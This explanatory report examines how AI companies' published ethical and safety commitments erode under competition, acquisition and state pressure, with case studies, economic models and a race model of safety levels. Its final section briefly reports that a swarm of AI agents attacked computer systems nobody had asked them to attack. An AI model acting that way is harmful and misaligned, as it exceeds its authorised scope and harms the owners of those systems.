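# How durable AI company ethical commitments are under acquisition, competition and state pressure

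## What an ethical commitment is and what makes it bind

AI companies publish limits on what customers may do with their products and on how they will build new ones. Google ruled out work on weapons in the AI principles it issued in 2018. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has refused to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Other promises concern development, such as not training a more capable model until certain safeguards are ready. No law required most of these promises, and buyers, investors, rivals and governments have since given companies reasons to take them back.

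In this report, a commitment is a company's stated limit on its own conduct, or on the use of its products, that it could profit from dropping. A chatbot maker's promise never to mine coal doesn't qualify, because the company gives up nothing by making it and keeping it tells us nothing about the company. A commitment is durable if it still constrains the company once keeping it goes against the company's interests, so years of compliance in easy conditions are weak evidence of durability. Some companies go further and declare a red line, a use they say they will refuse however much money they are offered or pressure they face.

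The wording of a commitment determines much of what it binds a company to do. In July 2023 seven AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, and more companies signed later. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, and the companies intended to follow it until regulation on the same issues came into force. A company could therefore keep the commitments without applying them to any model it already sold.

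Commitments fail in four ways:

- Removal: the company deletes the text. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe. The commitment stood in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards.
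- Narrowing: the company adds exceptions. The first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency"; by Williams and Freund's account, the second version also allowed it when a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.
- Reinterpretation: the words stay and the company reads them more loosely. Elon Musk's company xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK, then released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.
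- Non-performance: the company does not do what it promised. When researchers scored 16 companies on their White House commitments, 11 got zero for securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

That last figure is hard to interpret because the researchers could score only what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also get zero. More generally, anyone can spot a deleted commitment by comparing two copies of a document, but outsiders may see no evidence when a company fails to do what it promised.

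### The forms a commitment takes

The same promise can sit in a blog post or in a statute. The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company alone | Anyone, if the conduct is public; otherwise mainly staff | Staff, customers and the press, through reputation; a consumer regulator, if the statement misled buyers |
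| Usage policy (terms stating what customers may not do) | The company alone | Mainly the company, by monitoring customers | The company, by cutting a customer off |
| Contract clause | The parties, by agreement | The parties | Either party, in court |
| Technical limit | Whoever controls the running system | Whoever can test the system or read its logs | The system blocks the use automatically |
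| Charter provision | Directors and shareholders, under company law | Directors, and shareholders in part | Usually directors or shareholders, in court |
| Law | The legislature | Regulators, often with help from whistleblowers | Public authorities and courts |

A company can rewrite its own public statements and usage policies without outside approval, which weakens them as commitments. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page describes regular updates to its usage policy in response to how people use the models. Many of these edits are surely harmless. A usage policy also sets out obligations that customers owe the company, so if the company quietly waives a restriction for one large customer, the public has no contract to invoke.

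US consumer law offers a partial check. In 2024 staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that the agency would act against firms that attract users with privacy commitments and then secretly rewrite their terms. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had asked both for documents on safeguards, marketing and privacy. But the FTC's authority here concerns harm to consumers, and it does not easily extend to people watched by someone else's AI system, who have bought nothing.

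Both parties must agree to change a contract clause. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes usage restrictions on technology as extremely common, for instance limits on where or in which industries a customer may use it. But when a customer agrees not to use a model for surveillance, the customer is the only party besides the company that must agree to drop the restriction, and the customer may want it dropped.

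Technical limits include the safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring that a provider runs around a model) and refusals trained into the model. They work without anyone having to notice a breach and complain. Their strength depends on who controls them. A filter that an engineer can switch off in an afternoon is weaker than a decent contract, wherever it ranks in the table.

A charter provision is a promise written into the company's founding legal document. One version is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Changing a charter requires formal votes, which slows the change, but the voters may be the people who stand to gain from it.

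Law is the only form of commitment that a company cannot rewrite with the consent of its shareholders or customers. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records as enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to implement and publish a safety framework. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains that a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general may seek, and adds that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. But the developer still writes the framework, so a law of this kind constrains a company from breaking its promises much more than from openly removing them, because a company can't break a promise it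 has already removed.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

It is tempting to explain broken commitments by bad faith. Two classic works in economics explain why good faith would not be enough.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows the true figure, the buyer's insistence on $16,000 is unconvincing. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

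An AI company under pressure from a powerful customer is in a similar position. There is little to negotiate if the company cannot lift a restriction, but the customer has good reason to keep asking if everyone knows the company can lift it by editing a web page.

Schelling also examined how such commitments fail. The seller can pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, so a contractual commitment holds only as long as the other party is hard to reach or has no reason to deal. Reputation can serve as the pledge instead, but only if both the promise and the outcome are public. Vague terms also let a party escape a commitment, because nobody can measure whether a country has promoted exports "as much as possible" (a promise of "appropriate" safeguards has the same defect). And a party that wants to concede will look for a rationalised reinterpretation of the original commitment,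 which Schelling called casuistry. He described this failure, the third in the list above, about seventy years before xAI's coding model.

He also observed that the right to be sued gives a party the power to make a promise, because nobody will lend to it or contract with it if no court can hold it to its word. Many AI commitments are addressed to the public, which generally cannot sue to enforce them.

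Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when someone makes it can stop being best later, even if that person's goals never change and nothing unexpected happens. Their simplest example is patents. Before an invention exists, a government does well to promise patent protection because the promise encourages people to invent. Once the invention exists, the efficient course is to withhold the patent and let everyone use it.

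Their two-period model shows how the problem arises. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period and π₂ the policy in the second. People act on the policy they expect, so a plan made in advance has to count the effect of π₂ on x₁. By the second period, x₁ can no longer change, so the government stops counting that effect. Unless the effect had no value, a different π₂ is now best. A government that always picks the best available action will therefore do worse overall than one that had bound itself to its original plan. They stressed that the reason is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

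The parallel with AI companies is a fairly direct inference. A promise of restraint helps a young company recruit researchers who worry about the technology, and it may win customers and make legislators less eager to act. Once the researchers have joined and the customers have signed, the company already has much of that benefit, and the promise mostly limits what it can do, even if the founders were sincere when they made it.

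Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow to change and simple enough to make any deviation obvious. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. Few AI commitments have these features. The parallel is limited, though, because a company expects to keep recruiting staff and signing customers, and breaking one promise makes its next one less credible. Schelling thought many agreements hold for this reason: future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating today. Time inconsistency therefore creates a temptation to break a commitment, but whether a company does so depends on whether the immediate gain outweighs the future dealings it would lose.

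### A simple rule for when a commitment holds

The sums can be put in one line. This is an illustration devised for this reference, not a finding from the literature. A company keeps a commitment when

G < p × S + C

G is the gain from dropping the commitment, or the loss that dropping it avoids. p is the chance somebody notices the breach, and S is the penalty if they do, which includes lost customers and staff as well as fines. C is the direct cost of undoing the commitment, such as rebuilding a system or buying out a contract.

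In a hypothetical case, a government offers a company a $200 million contract on the condition that it drops a restriction. There is a 0.3 chance that outsiders find out, which would cost the company $300 million. If the restriction is only written in a policy, removing it costs nothing (C = 0), so the expected cost of dropping it is 0.3 × $300 million, or $90 million. That is less than the contract is worth, so the company drops the restriction. If the restriction is built into the product and removing it would cost $150 million, the expected cost rises to $240 million and the company keeps it.

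A higher chance of exposure could have the same effect as engineering. With C still at zero, raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 brings the right-hand side to $210 million, just enough to outweigh the $200 million contract. A legal fine on the California scale would add little, because even if detection were certain, $1 million for a single violation is only half of one per cent of the contract. A large enough G will exceed any fixed total on the right-hand side, which is a reason to be sceptical of red lines until a company has turned down something big.

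The outside pressures work on different terms:

- An acquisition mostly changes S and C. The new owner has its own reputation, which may not depend on the promises of the firm it bought, and it may have the power to rewrite the charter or merge the systems that made the promise expensive to undo.
- Competition raises G, because the company now also stands to avoid falling behind. It can lower S too, since customers have nowhere better to go once every rival has dropped the same limit.
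- Investors raise G when they make capital conditional on change. Those with enough votes can also lower C.
- The state can move every term. It can enlarge G with a contract or with a threat, lower p by classifying the work, and raise S by penalising broken promises. It can also cut C, for example by paying for the re-engineering.

The rule treats the company as a single actor weighing gains and losses, but the people who wrote a promise may disagree with the people who would profit by dropping it, and some of them would accept a loss rather than break their word. Nobody knows p or S in advance, either. The rule is mainly useful for asking which term a proposed safeguard is supposed to change, and by how much.

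### Durable is not the same as right

Nothing so far implies that a company should keep every commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued at length for revision. He was defending his own work, having led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, but his argument deserves an answer. He called a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes the wrong thing harder to do if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, and the right thing harder if they did not. In his view, changing good policies for bad reasons is what should be difficult.

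Karnofsky also described enormous pressure under the old policy to find that a model had not crossed certain capability thresholds, because finding that it had could have forced Anthropic to pause. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. If he is right, a very strict promise can corrupt the measurements that are supposed to trigger it. Anthropic (2026) added that some of the safeguards required at its higher thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

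Critics of the change accepted part of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that breaking a commitment officially showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They also reported that the revision had led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments generally. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy, yet many readers took the pause commitment as binding. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

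It is hard to tell a justified revision of a commitment from a convenient one. Time inconsistency predicts that when a promise becomes burdensome, the people who have to keep it will think it sensible to drop it, and they will usually have real arguments. Their sincerity is therefore only weak evidence that the revision is justified. It is more useful to check whether the company said beforehand what would justify a change, and whether anyone who does not profit from the change had to agree to it.

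## How published limits on military and surveillance work are narrowed or removed

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened a limit on military work. Each company could do this alone because the limits were in its own principles or usage policies. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted face recognition in June 2020 and have mostly kept their promises, partly because the promises covered less than they seemed to. Such limits tend to go through similar stages, though few go through all of them: the company adopts the limit, makes exceptions, interprets it loosely and eventually deletes it.

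### Adoption

Google published its AI principles in June 2018. Thousands of employees had by then signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google called the principles "concrete standards" and listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

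- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, and anything else with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing injury to people or directly facilitating it
- surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

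The first item lets Google weigh the harms against the benefits itself. The surveillance clause depends on norms that Google did not name, and governments disagree about which surveillance is acceptable. The weapons clause is firmer, but "principal purpose" could allow general-purpose tools. If Google sold software that labels vehicles in aerial video and an officer used the labels to choose a target, Google could argue that the software's principal purpose is labelling. A critic could answer that it directly facilitates injury, and nobody outside Google had the authority to settle the dispute.

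Google never promised to avoid military customers. The same document committed it to continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said Google was willing to adapt its approach over time, and a later edition of Google's *AI Principles* added, under the four exclusions, that "this list may evolve". Google did not say what would justify a change.

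### Exceptions

Meta narrowed its limit by exempting particular users. The acceptable use policy for its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, prohibited military and warfare uses. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. Meta argued that American open models should serve the security of the US and its allies and should become the global standard ahead of China's. It later extended the exception to allied governments and kept the general ban for everyone else.

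Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised, but had no practical way to prevent it because it couldn't switch off a model running on someone else's computers. The ban probably had most effect on organisations whose lawyers check licences, such as American defence contractors, and Meta may therefore have exempted many of the users the ban had constrained.

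### Loose reading

The companies made their face recognition promises within four days of one another, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The promises differed in what they covered and how long they would last.

In a letter to Congress on 8 June 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software and opposed any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He gave no end date. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £54.7 million to build a biometrics platform, including face matching, for British police and immigration services. IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance. The wording of the letter supports that reading,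 but many people had taken it to mean that IBM was leaving the face recognition business, and the company's reputation had benefited from that impression.

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, on 10 June 2020, and said it hoped the year would give Congress time to legislate. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium until further notice. Its service terms restrict only the face comparison feature, which police departments may not use in criminal investigations except to help find missing people. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the Department of Justice had disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition, with the stated aim of finding items such as weapons and explosives in images and video. Amazon maintained that the moratorium concerned face comparison.

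Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June 2020 that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. The pledge did not cover federal agencies or foreign police, but Microsoft has since strengthened it for US police. In 2022 the company restricted access to its face recognition service and kept US police from using it. In 2024 it added a similar prohibition for state and local police to the rules for the OpenAI models it resells.

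IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had not formally withdrawn their promises by the end of 2024. This is some evidence that a voluntary limit can last, but it is not strong, because the companies were probably giving up little revenue. Specialist firms already served much of the police market.

### Deletion

OpenAI's limit was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the new version kept a rule against harming yourself or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". The old rule arguably covered all military work, including administrative work, while the new one requires someone to judge the effect of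 each use.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which was part of a rewrite that the company said would make the page clearer and more readable. Clarity alone is a poor explanation, because the old wording left little doubt that it covered all military use, while a spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to tell The Intercept whether the new harm rule did. Felix later gave a better reason, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, the company added that it had been unclear whether "military" in the old policy allowed such projects. The old rule was blunt and the complaint is fair, but a narrow exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved it.

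Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, thought OpenAI's new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suggested that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" would let OpenAI support operational infrastructure as long as it wasn't developing weapons in a narrow sense.

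Events over the following eighteen months largely supported Suchman's view. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir partnered to offer AI services in classified environments to US defence and intelligence agencies, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was central to the partnership. In October OpenAI (2024) said it formally reviewed each proposed national security use and repeated that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Six weeks later it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence contractor, to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The rule against harming people allows this if the targets are drones, but OpenAI itself decides whether software that helps to stop a drone is part of a weapon, and therefore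 whether the rule against developing weapons allows it.

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI said the work would improve healthcare for service members, streamline acquisition data and support "proactive cyber defense", all within its usage policies. The Pentagon's announcement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Awards $200 mn AI Contract to OpenAI* (2025), described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Google, xAI and Anthropic also agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), and the Pentagon sought to extend the deals to classified networks in 2026. That July OpenAI published principles for national security work that it called "an evolution in our approach", a franker account than it had given in January 2024.

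The original ban may also have had little effect. Gizmodo, citing a Wired report based on unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service in 2023, while the ban was in force. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's own terms. If the report is right, a customer could avoid OpenAI's rule by buying the same models from a reseller.

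Google removed all four exclusions from its *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025. The nearest replacement is a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google had ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened those legal and human rights principles in 2018, but the revised version makes them one of several things it considers in its internal procedures, alongside users' goals. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

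Google now commits to developing and deploying AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, which is nearly the same test it set in 2018 for the projects it allowed. In practice, the revision brought weapons and surveillance under the test that already applied to everything else.

James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that the G7, standards bodies and individual democracies had published common frameworks for it. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, and said that democracies should lead and companies should help to support national security. HR Grapevine (2025) quoted Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, as saying, "A lot has changed since 2018".

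Of these reasons, the geopolitical argument is the one that supports deletion, because it implies that democracies may need the weapons and surveillance tools that Google had refused to build. A risk management framework helps a company assess a project, but it doesn't replace a decision to refuse one. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis also argued that AI models were now widely available and largely "commoditized". This has some force, since Google's refusal prevents less harm if an army can buy a similar model elsewhere, but it also means that the army needs Google less. Hassabis said too that the company was duty bound to help where it was "uniquely suited", and gave defences against cyber and biological attacks as examples. But the 2018 principles had expressly allowed cybersecurity work with the military, and none of the four exclusions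 ruled out defensive biology.

Hassabis also told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He may well have meant it, but the company had stopped promising to act on those values. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recounts that he could not reconcile a similar assurance with the new text and raised the discrepancy on an internal channel.

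Manyika and Hassabis's blog post announced that Google was updating its principles but did not mention the exclusions it had removed, so readers could easily have missed the change. Google also added a note to its 2018 post redirecting readers to the new version, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), three senators complained about the omission and asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting any project that conflicted with the 2018 text. Fortune (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but does not show that the government asked for the change.

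Human Rights Watch, in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), argued that the episode proved voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. It conceded that outsiders could not tell how closely Google had followed the old principles. Even so, employees had been able to cite them when they objected to a project. Staff who object today have to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which is much harder than citing a rule that forbids the work.

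### The cases compared

All six companies could edit or interpret their limits without outside consent. They differed in how openly they did so, perhaps partly because they made different kinds of changes. A company that exempts some users has to tell them, so Meta had a practical reason to publicise its exception. OpenAI and Google didn't have that reason when they deleted text that applied to everyone.

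The promises also had different conditions for ending. Microsoft tied its promise to a national law, and the public can check whether Congress has passed one. Amazon's first moratorium had a fixed end date, which forced the company to make a public decision a year later. Google had said only that it would adapt as it learned, so it alone could judge when to change its promise.

| Company and limit | Adopted | Changed | Way it changed | Notice given | Reason offered |
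|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: weapons and surveillance | June 2018 | February 2025 | Removal | Blog post that did not mention the deletions | Wider availability of AI, common standards, geopolitical competition |
| OpenAI: "military and warfare" | Before 2024 | January 2024 | Removal, with a narrower rule on weapons and harm kept | None | Clarity, and room for national security work |
| Meta: military use of Llama | 2023 | November 2024 | Narrowing | Public announcement | US and allied security, competition with China |
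| IBM: general-purpose face recognition | June 2020 | Contract reported in 2023 | Reinterpretation | None before press reports | The system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance |
| Amazon: police use of Rekognition | June 2020 | May 2021 | Extension without an end date, within a narrow scope | Public statement | Originally, to give Congress time to legislate |
| Microsoft: face recognition for US police | June 2020 | 2022 and 2024 | Extension to more products | Published policies | Originally, the lack of a national law |

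## Competition and promises that depend on rivals

Google's reasons for deleting its limits on weapons and surveillance work apply to any limit that rivals do not share. If one company refuses a sale, the customer can go to a rival, as when rivals signed Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused. The limit then prevents less harm and puts the company at a greater disadvantage, because the rival can spend the revenue on its next model. Even a company that did not care about profit would therefore have some reason to reconsider a limit that no rival observed.

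### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how far such pressure could go. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

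A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Take the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team trims its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won some of those races anyway, and in those it has added risk for nothing, which costs ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

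s = μ/(en), or 1 if that figure is above 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

If every team instead knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e (at most 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more care than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut precautions and overtake. The leader can therefore take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

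These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally increase the danger. But adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (a high μ). In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

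In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's position, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the positions than for each to know only its own. AI companies sell their models and publish test scores, so the real industry is probably closest to the right-hand column.

A company that sincerely believes its rivals would misuse powerful AI, or hand it to a dictatorship, has high enmity (e) even if it feels no spite towards them, and the model predicts that it will cut precautions as a result. This is uncomfortable for companies founded on the idea that a careful developer should build powerful AI first.

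The model is simplified to one race with one winner, and the teams cannot make agreements, lose customers or pay fines. Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages only illustrate how the pressures interact.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, address much of what the race model omits. All three then worked at OpenAI. They described safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by taking less. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate can still compete over everything else.

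Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its rival will cooperate. It gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cuts corners while the rival cooperates, and d if both cut corners. It should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Companies therefore have more reason to cooperate when trust is higher (p), when they gain more from all being careful (a), when a company loses less by being the only careful one (b), when it gains less by cheating a careful rival (c), and when a general race to the bottom would be worse for everyone (d).

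With invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the company needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep its promise. A fine that cuts c to 6 lowers the threshold to one half. If c were 12, even certainty would not be enough.

Askell and colleagues argued that drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They also noted that self-regulation by the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose sanctions. They added that the problem is smaller if being first is worth less than people assume, since latecomers can often copy the leader's research.

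They wanted companies to be more open, because a company that can show it is cooperating earns trust. Armstrong and colleagues' warning in the race model was about knowledge of capabilities, which is mostly different information, so the two works conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues also accepted that secrecy could get in the way of trust. A company could in principle prove that its safeguards work without revealing how good its next model is, although an outsider who inspects the safeguards will usually learn both.

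### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. However, OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned.

Later clauses mostly deal with careless rivals. OpenAI added one to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached conditions: it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

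The conditions make a quiet retreat harder, but they are weaker than they look. If a rival's model already helps people to build a weapon, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the worse the rival behaves, the more easily OpenAI can meet the condition on overall risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. On an imaginary ten-point scale of protection, OpenAI could drop from eight to four because a rival had released a model at three.

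Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the original duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promised to stay in line with them when it was confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

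OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's differ most when the companies are unsure what rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic has no duty to follow its industry-wide recommendations until it is confident that rivals are following them. Anthropic did keep some plans that don't depend on rivals, including its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

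Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

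Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from these results that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived before the results. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could achieve the higher safeguards alone, and the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

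This argument has considerable merit, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competition to make keeping it too costly. The safeguards it had already introduced under the old policy had come at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, which is some evidence that a unilateral promise can lead rivals to make similar ones.

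The rewrite also affects what other companies will promise. Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't. In the terms used by Askell and colleagues, the rewrite lowers p for every other company, because a rival deciding whether to hold back now has less reason to expect Anthropic to do the same.

### The 20% compute pledge

Competition also threatens promises that don't mention rivals, if keeping them requires scarce resources. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on superalignment, or methods for controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

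In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

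Altman presented this as the same promise, but it was a different one. The 2023 pledge was for research on controlling future systems. Safety efforts across a company can include filtering the outputs of today's chatbot, which OpenAI would need to do anyway. So if Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI first failed to keep the pledge and then reinterpreted it. Outsiders can't verify whether it kept the pledge, because OpenAI published no accounts of how it used its chips.

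The reported failure is more telling because the original promise was based only on the chips OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, so it became a smaller share of the company's resources with each new purchase. OpenAI apparently still found it too much to give up at a time when any chip lent to the team could not be used to serve customers or train the next product.

### Restraint in late 2026

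In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his position on the speed of AI development. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did.

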